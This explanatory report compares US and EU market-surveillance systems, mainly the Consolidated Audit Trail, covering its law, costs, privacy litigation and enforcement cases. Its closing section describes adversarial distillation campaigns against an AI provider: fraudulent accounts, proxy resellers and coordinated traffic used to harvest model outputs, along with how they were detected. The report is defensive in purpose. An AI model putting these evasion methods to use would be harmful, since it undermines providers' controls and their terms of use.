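To find the scheme from the earlier example, they could first search for customers who did most of the buying in a stock during any ten-minute period. They could then search for the same customer IDs among people trading options on that stock, and add up each person's gains and losses. The trader's $6,000 loss and $25,000 gain would appear side by side.

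The trades of many innocent firms would fit the same pattern. Options dealers routinely buy and sell the underlying shares to protect themselves against price changes, and they often lose on one while gaining on the other. An investigator would have to distinguish them from manipulators by looking at when and why they traded. The investigator would also have to ask a broker for the customer's name, since the CAT no longer holds names.

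Before the CAT, regulators had several audit trails that covered different parts of the market. FINRA's predecessor built the best known, the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), under a 1996 settlement with the SEC. OATS began with orders for shares on Nasdaq and grew to include all exchange-listed shares. FINRA combined OATS with data from the exchanges that had hired it for surveillance, so it could follow an order for shares across much of the market. OATS did not cover options, so the options exchanges ran a separate trail through the ISG.

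Combining records from such systems was slow and prone to error. The SEC noted in 2016 that some systems shared no field detailed enough to match their records. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, after finding the CAT's data reliable enough to replace it.

The older blue sheets, which regulators still use, identify customers but show only completed trades. They don't help detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they are filled. Someone who wants to sell 500 shares might first place buy orders for 20,000, wait for others to raise their bids, sell the 500 and cancel the buy orders. A blue sheet would show only the sale. The CAT also records the buy orders and their cancellation, with times and a customer ID, so investigators can check whether the same person does this every day.

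Since March 2026, the CAT's operator has been free to delete data more than three years old, and most options dealers' quotes after six months. When the SEC sued Avalon in 2017, some of the trading at issue was more than four years old, so the current rule would have allowed those records to be deleted before the suit.

### European reports start with the trade

The European Union has no equivalent central database of orders. Investment firms report their trades to a national authority by the end of the next working day, and the authorities pass reports to one another. The EU standard for these reports, *RTS 22* (2016), defines transactions to include purchases, sales and other ways of acquiring or disposing of an instrument. It also requires firms to mark changes in the size of an existing contract, so that authorities can tell them from new trades.

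If the customer from the earlier example traded in Europe, and each exchange filled its part in a single trade, the broker would send two reports, one for 500 shares and one for 300. Neither report would include the 200 cancelled shares.

Suppose the broker is in Germany and the shares trade mainly in Paris. The broker reports to the German authority, which forwards the reports to its French counterpart through a system run by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA. The French authority receives reports on those shares from firms across the EU, and generally also receives reports on options linked to them, wherever the options trade. It can therefore compare both halves of a scheme like the earlier example without asking anyone else for the data.

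### Naming companies, people and trades

That comparison works only if firms in different countries identify the same customer the same way. For companies, funds and other organisations, they use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code. Governments backed the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which firms could lose money from Lehman Brothers' collapse.

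The first four characters of a legal entity identifier (LEI) show which organisation issued it, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two help catch typing errors. Software checks the code by replacing each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z. The resulting number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and a mistyped code will almost always fail this test. Anyone can look up an LEI in a public register and see the company's name, address and, often, its parent. A European firm is not allowed to trade for a company that is eligible for an LEI but does not have one.

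However, the register does not always reveal who is behind a company. A person who sets up three companies can obtain an LEI for each. The register lists as their parent the company that includes them in its accounts, but there may be no such company.

European firms identify private individuals, who do not have LEIs, by a country code followed by a national number, such as an Italian's tax code. Where the rules specify no such number, the firm builds a code from the date of birth and the first five letters of the first name and surname. Anna Schmidt, a German born on 5 March 1980, becomes DE19800305ANNA#SCHMI. Like the American customer ID, this code lets authorities match her trades at different brokers. But anyone who sees it learns her date of birth and most of her name, and two people with similar names and the same date of birth could share a code.

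The reports must also arrive in a form that computers can compare. European authorities require a single format based on ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. The CAT accepts two kinds of text file, and its operator has to convert them into a consistent form. SEC staff say this conversion can cause problems for people who later use the data. The SEC has asked whether firms should instead report in a format based on FIX, which many brokers and exchanges already use to send orders. FIX gives each piece of information a number, so 55 always means the symbol and 38 the quantity. Firms could then copy more of a report directly from the original order.

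### Orders and customers that stay out of view

In Europe, records of orders that never trade stay with the venue that received them. Each venue must store its orders for at least five years and hand them over if its national authority asks. To avoid sending a client's identity with every order, traders use short codes and tell the venue separately whom each code represents. Equiduct (2025), a European trading venue, has its members upload lists of these codes and gives them a daily file of the corrections they still need to make. A spoofer who places false orders in Paris to influence a price in Frankfurt therefore leaves evidence at two venues, and the authorities have to suspect something before they ask for it.

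The CAT brings those orders together, but only for shares and listed options, not futures. If a customer ties a share order to a futures trade at a combined price, the broker marks the share order as part of such a trade, but the CAT holds no record of the futures trade. Spoken offers on exchange trading floors are also exempt until July 2030.

The CAT also doesn't trace orders beyond the US border. When a foreign broker sends an order to an American one, the American broker reports it as a new order, and the foreign broker's customer may not appear in the CAT. To identify that customer, US regulators have to ask a foreign regulator, as they did before the CAT existed.

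Neither system can recognise two people working together. If one person buys the options and a friend pushes up the share price, they have different identifiers. The CAT would contain all their orders, but its records would not connect the friend's loss with the other person's gain.

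## What law makes exchanges share

Brokers and exchanges send records to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) because US law requires them to. The law also permits exchanges, which compete with one another, to run their surveillance jointly, and it protects them from many of the lawsuits that might follow. None of these provisions can replace the others, because a customer could still sue over a required report, and an exchange that was only permitted to share could still refuse a competitor's request for information.

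### The duty to police members

American brokers policed themselves long before Congress regulated them. A small group signed a private agreement after a stock-market crash in 1792, and later exchanges wrote and enforced their own rules. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left the exchanges to regulate their members under SEC oversight. The SEC (2024) recounts this history in a court brief defending the CAT.

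Under the Act, an exchange must generally register with the SEC to operate, and the SEC may accept it only if it is able to make its members obey the law. Its rules must aim to prevent fraud and manipulation, and it must discipline members who break them. An exchange can lose its registration if it fails to enforce the rules "absent reasonable justification or excuse", as SEC staff put it. To stay in business, brokers must join an exchange or FINRA.

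This duty concerns an exchange's own members. In the earlier example, the stock exchange must police the brokers that handled the purchase of 20,000 shares, but the duty does not directly oblige it to help the options exchange with its inquiry. The written agreement among ISG members covers that help.

Since 1934, Section 17 of the Act has given the SEC a more direct power to decide which records exchanges and brokers must make, keep and hand over. This power is the legal basis for the blue sheets, which regulators use to identify who was behind a trade.

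### How Rule 613 created the CAT

In 1975, Congress added Section 11A to the Act. Under this section, the SEC must help link the separate exchanges into a national market system, and may authorise or require self-regulatory organisations (SROs) to act jointly where they share authority. They do so through an agreement called a national market system plan. Once the SEC approves the plan, each SRO must follow it and make its members follow it.

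The SEC used this power to create the CAT in several steps:

1. In July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which ordered the SROs to write a plan for a database. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the plan had to cover customer and order information in all markets, from the moment an order begins until someone changes, cancels or fills it.
2. The SROs wrote the plan, and the SEC approved it in November 2016.
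3. The SROs adopted rules, again with the SEC's approval, that require their member brokers to report.

A broker that fails to report therefore breaks the rules of FINRA or an exchange, which can fine it. Under this arrangement, the SEC got a database it did not have to build or pay for, but competing exchanges had to agree on the design. That is probably one reason 12 years passed between the rule and the finished system.

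It also left the SROs to work out who would pay. An appeals court struck down one of their funding plans, according to Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, as Newsroom America reported in *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

### Why antitrust law allows the cooperation

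Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, especially agreements to refuse someone service. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) ordered its members to cut the private telephone and telegraph lines connecting them to a Texas broker, and would not tell the broker why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate did not excuse this. The broker had received no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them, and the SEC had no power to review such a decision until Congress granted it in 1975.

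The Court was more generous in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors had sued ten investment banks that sold shares in hundreds of new technology companies. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell the most popular shares only to buyers who gave something extra in return, such as inflated commissions or a promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court threw out the antitrust claims because it found them "clearly incompatible" with securities law. It considered four questions:

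- Does the SEC have authority to supervise the conduct?
- Does it use that authority?
- Could applying both sets of laws give firms conflicting instructions?
- Is the conduct central to what securities law regulates?

The third question was difficult because the SEC also disapproved of what the banks had allegedly done. But banks that sell new shares together have to discuss prices and customers, and the SEC permits much of this. The line between permitted and forbidden discussions is fine, and the Court expected juries in different cities to draw it differently. Banks that feared triple damages, the usual award in antitrust cases, might avoid cooperation that the SEC allows.

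The same reasoning would probably protect exchanges that share surveillance data. Suppose two exchanges compare their records on a broker, both bring disciplinary cases, and the broker sues them for conspiring to drive it out of business. Policing manipulation is one of the main purposes of securities law, and the SEC supervises this work closely and encourages exchanges to coordinate it. An antitrust verdict would discourage that coordination. This is an inference, though, since *Billing* was about the sale of new shares, not surveillance.

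*Billing* can also shield agreements that harm investors. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the securities statutes expressly preserve other legal remedies. The ruling helps only firms that a regulator actively supervises, so it is of little use to AI companies.

### Immunity for regulatory acts

An exchange that disciplines someone can expect to be sued, under antitrust law and on other grounds. US courts give exchanges and other self-regulatory organizations (SROs) absolute immunity from private claims for damages over their regulatory work. They reason that an SRO does work the SEC would otherwise have to do, and that nobody could sue the SEC for damages over that work. The immunity applies even if the SRO acted in bad faith.

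An exchange's immunity from lawsuits also covers passing information to the government. In *D'Alessio v. New York Stock Exchange* (2001), a floor broker claimed, among other things, that the NYSE had given prosecutors and the SEC misleading information about the broker's trading. A federal appeals court held that the NYSE was immune because referring suspected violations to the authorities is part of its job as a regulator.

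Exchanges have no such immunity when they act as businesses. An investor who lost money on shares in WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, sued over Nasdaq advertisements promoting the company. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), another appeals court let the claim go ahead because advertising is not regulation. In 2017 the court that decided *D'Alessio* likewise refused immunity to exchanges that sold faster data and connections to high-frequency traders.

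Anyone an SRO wrongly punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court, which may cancel the penalty, but they usually cannot recover the business they lost in the meantime. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington gave brokers some protection against this, ruling that FINRA probably cannot lawfully expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body should not have the final word on who may work in the industry, even temporarily.

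### What the European Union requires

The EU relies less on cooperation between exchanges and more on reports to public authorities. Its Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, requires trading venues and firms that professionally arrange or carry out trades to have systems for detecting insider dealing and manipulation. A venue or firm that reasonably suspects either must send its national authority a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The duty covers cancelled and changed orders, so it extends to spoofing. The firm must not tell the customer about the report.

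An authority that receives such a report must immediately pass it to the authorities of the venues concerned. The authorities also have a general duty to help one another and may refuse only in exceptional circumstances, such as when helping would harm national security or an investigation of their own. These duties are legally binding, unlike the IOSCO memorandum. An authority that gets no answer can take the matter to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

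The regulation also protects anyone who gives information to an authority as the regulation requires. Doing so does not breach any contract or confidentiality rule, and the person faces no liability for it. This protection covers only reports to authorities, so a venue that sent the same information to a competing venue would need some other legal basis.

Reports of suspicious orders, like requests between exchanges, are made only after someone becomes suspicious, and the daily trade reports leave out orders that never led to a trade. In 2024 the EU amended the regulation to require authorities that oversee venues with a lot of cross-border trading to set up a way to exchange order data. This should make those authorities less dependent on tips about the orders it covers.

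### Limits on using the data

An exchange with access to the whole market's orders could learn which brokers send their business to its rivals and try to win those brokers over. Rule 613 therefore allows SROs to use CAT data only for surveillance and regulation. They must keep it confidential and separate their regulatory staff from their commercial staff. An exchange may still make commercial use of the records it supplied itself, since it already had them.

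European authorities must also keep secret any information they receive under the regulation, unless the sending authority agreed to disclosure when it sent the information or legal proceedings require it.

### Is collecting everyone's trades a search?

These limits apply only once the data is in the system. In April 2024, two investors and a conservative think tank sued the SEC in Texas, arguing that the government should not be collecting the data at all. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant based on evidence against someone before they search that person's property, but the CAT collects the trades of millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

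*Plaintiffs Memorandum in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Stay* (2024), filed by NCLA, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs, argues that collecting the data is itself a search and a seizure. If so, restricting who can look at the data afterwards would not make the collection lawful. The plaintiffs also argue that Congress never authorised the CAT. They say Section 11A does not extend this far, and they invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

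The SEC replied that people have no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a broker. The Supreme Court took this view of bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). The SEC added that firms had collected the same kinds of information for decades, that it could already obtain them, and that the CAT merely puts them in one place. It cited Section 17, which gives it power over records, and Section 11A, which lets it order joint action, as its authority. It also argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court and 12 years too late, because the law gives people 60 days to challenge such a rule in a court of appeals.

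The SEC wanted the CAT because combined records reveal things that separate ones do not. They can reveal manipulation, but also an ordinary person's finances, which weakens the argument that the CAT merely combines existing records. Removing customers' names from the CAT reduced the harm that stolen data could do, but the customer IDs still connect each person's trades.

Two Supreme Court decisions about phones have helped the plaintiffs somewhat. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a long record of a phone's locations, even though the phone company holds it. *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) concerned a geofence warrant, which police use to obtain a company's data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. The Court ruled that obtaining location history this way is also a search, according to *Supreme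 Court Victory* (2026) by the ACLJ, an advocacy group that supported that outcome. Lawyers at Adams Duerk note in Law360's *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case* that the Court avoided the harder questions about such warrants.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) that the CAT is even more intrusive than the search in *Chatrie*. That seems doubtful, because a phone can record where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, often without the owner thinking about it, whereas an investor deliberately places each order through a firm whose records regulators have long been able to inspect. *Carpenter* also left the 1976 ruling on bank records in place, and trading records are much closer to bank records than to a map of someone's movements. But neither phone case involved a government-ordered database of everyone's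 transactions, so a court could reasonably decide that the scale of the CAT matters.

No court had settled this by July 2026. In its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to halt the CAT while the case continued. Judge Alan Albright thought that several of the plaintiffs' arguments had a substantial likelihood of success, but he did not analyse them one by one, so the order offers little guidance on the Fourth Amendment claim. He was more concerned that the CAT had already been in place for years and that, if it were halted, regulators would have no backup system and would permanently lose sight of a huge number of trades.

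In July 2025 the judge paused the case because the SEC was reviewing the CAT and said its changes might make the dispute unnecessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Wins Pause in Case Challenging Market Surveillance Tool* (2025). A second pause of six months followed. In July 2026 the SEC asked for a third, and the New Civil Liberties Alliance objected that no reform could fix a database that was unconstitutional from the start. In November the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT, and the public has until January 25, 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That would not resolve the privacy objection, because the government would then be collecting the records itself.

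| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Exchanges and FINRA police their members (Securities Exchange Act, Sections 6, 15A and 19); firms keep and hand over records (Section 17); SROs build and run the CAT (Section 11A and Rule 613) | Venues and firms detect and report suspicious orders and trades (Market Abuse Regulation, Article 16); authorities help one another (Article 25) |
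| Permission | SROs may act jointly (Section 11A) and divide their work (Section 17(d) and Rule 17d-2); antitrust law gives way where it clearly conflicts with securities law (*Credit Suisse v. Billing*) | Authorities may exchange confidential information (Articles 25 and 27) |
| Protection | SROs are immune from private damages claims over regulatory acts (court decisions, including *D'Alessio*) | People who give authorities information under the regulation face no liability for it (Article 23) |

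## Where shared market surveillance has failed

Regulators with all the legal powers they need can still miss a manipulation or take years to prove one. US regulators needed almost five months to explain the crash of May 6, 2010, because the records were spread across too many places. In India, a single exchange held the records of both halves of an alleged scheme, yet more than two years passed before anyone told the firm to stop. The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) so that US regulators could investigate faster, but the system took 14 years to complete and its cost grew to more than four times the original estimate.

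### Months to reconstruct one afternoon

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says in a letter to the SEC that the crash temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000. The SEC took months to work out what had happened, largely because it had neither the data nor the tools. Brokers, exchanges and FINRA each held only some of the records.

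The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published their explanation at the end of September. They said the trigger was one fund company's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his family's home in London.

US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the 2010 flash crash. They said he had tried to push prices down by placing large orders to sell E-mini futures, using software to keep moving the orders away from the market price so that they wouldn't be filled. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash, partly because he switched the software off shortly before prices fell fastest.

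Scattered records explain why regulators were slow to reconstruct the share trading, but not why it took five years to charge Sarao. The E-mini trades on one exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whose staff could see all of Sarao's orders there and had already asked about some of them. The SEC proposed the CAT within weeks of the crash. If the CAT had existed at the time of the crash, regulators would have had linked records of every share order about a week later. But it doesn't cover futures, so it would not have included Sarao's E-mini orders.

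### An exchange that held both halves

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indexes. It barred four of the group's companies from trading and said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million, according to Fortune, 2025) in alleged unlawful gains.

The case depends on how much larger the market for Bank Nifty options was than the market for the underlying shares. Bank Nifty is an index of 12 bank shares, and its options then expired every week. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reports that on January 17, 2024, an expiry day that SEBI analysed in detail, trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 shares. SEBI made this comparison after converting the options into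 the amount of shares that would carry the same risk. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares.

SEBI uses the example of a share priced at 100 rupees to explain why options are popular. A day before expiry, one rupee might buy call options on two such shares. At first, the options' combined value would rise and fall about as much as the price of one share, so the buyer gets 100 rupees' worth of exposure for one rupee. A trader with enough money can therefore move the index by trading in the small share market and profit in the much larger options market.

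According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up. While the index was high, it built a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. SEBI also alleges that on some expiry days the group traded heavily towards the close to move the final index level, which determines how much expiring options pay.

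SEBI began by adding up the group's profits and losses from January 2023 to March 2025:

| What the group traded | Profit or loss (billions of rupees) |
|---|---|
| Index options | +432.9 |
| Stock options | +9.0 |
| Index futures | −1.9 |
| Shares | −2.9 |
| Stock futures | −72.1 |
| Total | +365.0 |

The group lost money on shares and made money on options, as in the earlier example, but honest options dealers can show the same pattern. SEBI stressed that profits are not a sign of illegality and used them only to choose which days to study more closely. The table covers all the group's trading on the exchange over 27 months, while SEBI's allegations, according to Informist, concern at least 18 expiry days for Bank Nifty and three for another index, the Nifty 50.

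The four companies traded through separate accounts. SEBI first connected them through the Jane Street email domain they had given when opening the accounts. Without that link, the pattern would have been harder to see, because one company made nearly all the losses on shares and another made most of the profit on index options.

Nobody needed to pool data from competing exchanges to find this, since the figures in the table all came from the National Stock Exchange (NSE). But SEBI started looking only in April 2024, after press reports about a lawsuit in New York in which Jane Street accused a rival, Millennium, of using its secret strategy for Indian options. The rest of SEBI's chronology runs as follows:

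- In July 2024 SEBI asked the NSE to examine the trading, and in August Jane Street explained its trades in writing.
- In November the NSE delivered its report.
- In December SEBI noticed abnormal volatility on expiry days and set up a new team.
- On February 4, 2025, the team reached a provisional view that the group was breaking the rules, and two days later the NSE sent a warning letter.
- In May SEBI found that the group was still running very large positions in index options.
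- On July 3 SEBI issued its order.

So 15 months passed between the press reports and the order, and five between the team's provisional view and the order.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the tribunal that hears appeals against SEBI that the bank shares rose and fell regardless of the firm's trading, and rose when it was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The rise proves little, because other traders may have been buying more than Jane Street sold. SEBI will have to show how the index would have moved without Jane Street's orders, and even a record of every order cannot show that directly.

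Jane Street's better argument rests on the earlier inquiries. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports the firm's claim that it was cleared by both the NSE's report and one by SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024. Both covered trading from January 2023 to April 2024, more than half the period in SEBI's order. The order's chronology lists the NSE's report without giving its conclusion. If Jane Street describes the two reports correctly, either there was no manipulation to find, or two teams with access to the exchange's records missed it, which would be a failure of surveillance.

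The tribunal has not yet reached that question. Jane Street wants more documents first, including order logs that identify the other side of each trade. SEBI replied that it had handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it alleged no collusion with them. It also said the firm should explain its trading instead of asking for more documents, as Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reported. On October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI lifted the trading ban after Jane Street deposited the money, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

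### A decade late and over budget

The CAT was years late in starting to collect data. The SEC proposed it in May 2010 but took more than six years to approve the exchanges' plan. The exchanges then had to replace the contractor running the system, and brokers began reporting only in 2020.

When the SEC approved the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2016, the upper estimate of its annual running cost was about $55 million, but by November 2024 the projection exceeded $248 million. The SEC's fact sheet *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) attributes part of the increase to much heavier trading than expected. In 2024 the CAT received more than ten times as many records as planned. Dividing cost by volume gives roughly $3.80 per million records in the plan and $1.60 in practice.

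The CAT's cost per record fell while its total cost more than quadrupled. This suggests that the increase came mainly from the decision to keep so many records, perhaps 40% of them options quotes, most of which never lead to a trade. The lower cost per record does not show that the exchanges ran the CAT efficiently, because computing also became cheaper over those years.

The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the annual budget by more than $100 million. In December 2025 the exchanges proposed a package of savings, which the SEC (2026) took up in a release the following March. Better Markets objects to data now being allowed to be deleted after three years. The SEC generally has five years to sue for securities fraud, so investigators may lose records they could still use in court.

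### Who controlled the spending and who paid

Under the CAT's plan, a committee of the exchanges and FINRA decides how to fund the system, including what to charge brokers, according to the Federal Register notice on the fees. Brokers have to pay but have no vote. The SEC uses the data but pays only for its own staff and systems. SIFMA, the trade association for US brokers and investment banks, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC therefore has no reason to care what the system costs.

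SIFMA's argument is partly self-interested, but the incentives were poor. If the committee were considering a feature that cost $10 million a year, exchanges that had to pay a third would have some reason to refuse, because they would lose about $3.3 million a year. They would no longer have that reason if they could pass their whole share on to brokers.

The funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 allowed the exchanges to pass all their costs for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on to brokers. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out that approval. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on all their costs, and that the SEC had relied on an economic analysis from 2016 even though the CAT had turned out to be far more expensive. The court did not rule on whether the CAT itself is lawful.

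The exchanges submitted a revised funding plan that September, and the SEC ruled on it in March 2026. Since May, brokers have paid fees intended to recover about two-thirds of the CAT's budgeted costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Chips In Micro-Fees for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). SIFMA still says that its members and their customers bear "the overwhelming majority" of the cost.

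### What the money has bought

Better Markets thinks the CAT is worth its price. In its letter it cites three enforcement cases in which the SEC said its staff had analysed CAT data:

- Lawrence Billimek worked for a large asset manager and allegedly told Alan Williams about its trades in advance. Williams traded first, and the scheme made at least $47 million.
- Justin Chen and Jun Zhen worked for a company that helped clients with public filings. The SEC alleged that they made over $2 million by trading on clients' unpublished news.
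- Zachary Stevenson allegedly made more than $380,000 by spoofing thinly traded securities, sometimes through accounts at different brokers or in other people's names.

Better Markets says the SEC could not have uncovered the misconduct in these three cases without the CAT. That seems too strong for the front-running and insider-trading cases, because blue sheets could also have revealed those trades, though more slowly. The Stevenson case is the smallest of the three but better evidence for the CAT, because it depended on cancelled orders, which blue sheets leave out. None of the three cases shows how often the CAT's records led staff to a scheme without a tip or an earlier suspicion.

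Better Markets also compares the CAT's cost with the harm from fraud. US courts sentenced people in 202 securities and investment fraud cases in 2025, with a median loss of about $3.7 million. Multiplying the two gives more than $750 million, three times the CAT's cost at its peak. But this figure measures how much fraud there is, not how much the CAT prevents. The exchanges first set the CAT's 2026 budget at $156 million, so to pay for itself at that level it would have to prevent losses equal to about a fifth of the $750 million every year. Better Markets could fairly reply that the true total is much higher because prosecutors catch only a small part of all fraud, but many investment frauds, such as fake funds, never involve an order on an exchange.

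### A store worth stealing

Putting the whole market's orders in one place also creates a target for thieves. Even without names attached, the data could reveal a large investor's trading strategy. SIFMA is particularly worried about copies. It understands that regulators can download large parts of the database to their own systems, and each copy gives hackers another place to break in. It wants the SEC to return to a 2020 proposal that would have regulators analyse the data inside a secure workspace.

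Outsiders can't easily judge the danger because the CAT's operators don't disclose their security practices. Neither SIFMA nor Better Markets points to an actual theft from the CAT. But in 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's own system for company filings, and traders profited from unpublished earnings reports taken from it.

On January 13, 2026, the SEC allowed the CAT to stop collecting and keeping much of its personal data, including names, addresses and years of birth. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) notes that regulators can still connect trades to a person by following the CAT's customer ID and asking the broker whose it is.

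SIFMA welcomed the change. Better Markets argues that it protects nobody, because thieves can steal the same details from brokers and banks. But a breach at one broker exposes only that broker's customers, whereas the CAT covered the customers of every broker.

Better Markets is more convincing about the burden on investigators, who now have to make an extra request whenever they want a name. They have also lost a way of finding accomplices. If a spoofer opens an account in a cousin's name, it has a different customer ID from the spoofer's own account. Investigators could once have noticed that the two accounts had the same address, but now they have to suspect both accounts and ask the brokers about each to find that out. The CAT could in principle store a coded version of each address, as it does with taxpayer numbers, though two spellings of one address would produce different codes.

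Better Markets says the SEC considered keeping the data and adding stronger encryption, but rejected this because it could be costly for the industry. SIFMA's alternative is a secure channel through which regulators could quickly ask brokers for the identities behind suspicious trades. For shares and listed options, it would replace blue sheets, which SIFMA considers much less secure than the CAT. The channel would shorten the delay but would not help investigators who don't yet know which accounts to ask about.

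### Profits outside the CAT

Futures were already missing from the CAT when Sarao's case became public, and newer products have widened the gap. In the May speech to the ISG, the SEC official named three that let people bet on US shares, often on offshore venues:

- Tokenised assets are digital tokens on a blockchain, and some of them track the price of a share.
- Event contracts pay a fixed sum if something happens, such as a share closing above $50.
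- Perpetual futures are futures with no expiry date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep their price close to that of the share.

In the earlier example, the trader could have used perpetual futures on a foreign platform instead of listed options. The CAT would then show the purchase of 20,000 shares and the $6,000 loss, but not the profit that explained the loss. An event contract could make the scheme simpler, since the trader would only have to keep the price above $50 for a moment at the close.

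The official said cross-market surveillance must cover this activity and that the ISG has a key role in that. But the ISG admits only authorised market operators, so it cannot require anything of a platform that has avoided getting a licence. When such a platform refuses to help, US regulators depend on a foreign regulator that may lack the power or the will to get its records. Adding these products to the CAT would not solve this, because the SEC cannot easily make an offshore platform report. The extra data would also make the system more expensive.

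### The SEC's plan to take over

On April 16, 2026, the SEC opened a review of the CAT and the older sources of trading data. It asked for comments on almost everything, including the CAT's purpose, funding, design and security, and how to weigh civil liberties against what regulators need, and it received hundreds. In August its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would restructure the system and examine whether it had the resources to oversee it, as Roland reported.

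The SEC published its proposal on November 20. It would rescind Rule 613, as Newsroom America reported, and 29 exchanges and associations would no longer have to run the CAT jointly. According to Legis1, the SEC would own and operate the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as they do now, directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Most firms' clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, while clocks that record only manual orders and allocations would have to stay within one second.

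The SEC's proposal to restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is close to what SIFMA had asked for, and SIFMA supports it, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had also favoured funding through Congress. Better Markets wrote its letter five months before the proposal, and its main concern was that the SEC would weaken the CAT, rather than who would run it. Better Markets wants no further cuts to the data. SIFMA wants lower costs, but not if the savings shift expenses to firms or delay the retirement of blue sheets. Both groups think the CAT should survive and that blue sheets are a poor substitute, but they disagree about how much personal data and money the CAT needs.

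Making the SEC pay for the CAT would address SIFMA's complaint about incentives. If an extra $10 million for the CAT meant $10 million less for investigators, the SEC would have to decide which was more useful. Investors might not save much, though, because the SEC already offsets its budget with fees on securities sales, and Congress could cover the CAT the same way.

The change would also make surveillance depend on Congress's annual budget. MOSS, the SEC's first attempt at a central system, ended when a new chairman abandoned it, even though its funding was still authorised. A future chairman or Congress could weaken the CAT less visibly, by giving it too little money to store or analyse the data. The exchanges could not easily fill the gap, since they would no longer own the database. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked that all self-regulatory organisations have equal access to it, which they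 will need to keep looking for manipulation that spans exchanges.

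## What is known about misuse that crosses AI providers

US regulators can search one database for a customer who traded on several exchanges. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so most of the evidence on cross-provider misuse comes from providers' reports of what they found on their own services. Some of the cases are convincing, but they don't show how common the problem is.

The best numbers on misuse that crosses providers concern distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation means collecting answers from another company's model on a large scale, against that company's terms of use, to train a competing model.

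### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. Anthropic gave separate counts and evidence for each company:

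- **DeepSeek, over 150,000 exchanges.** The accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot, over 3.4 million.** Hundreds of accounts of different types made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
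- **MiniMax, over 13 million.** Metadata and shared infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

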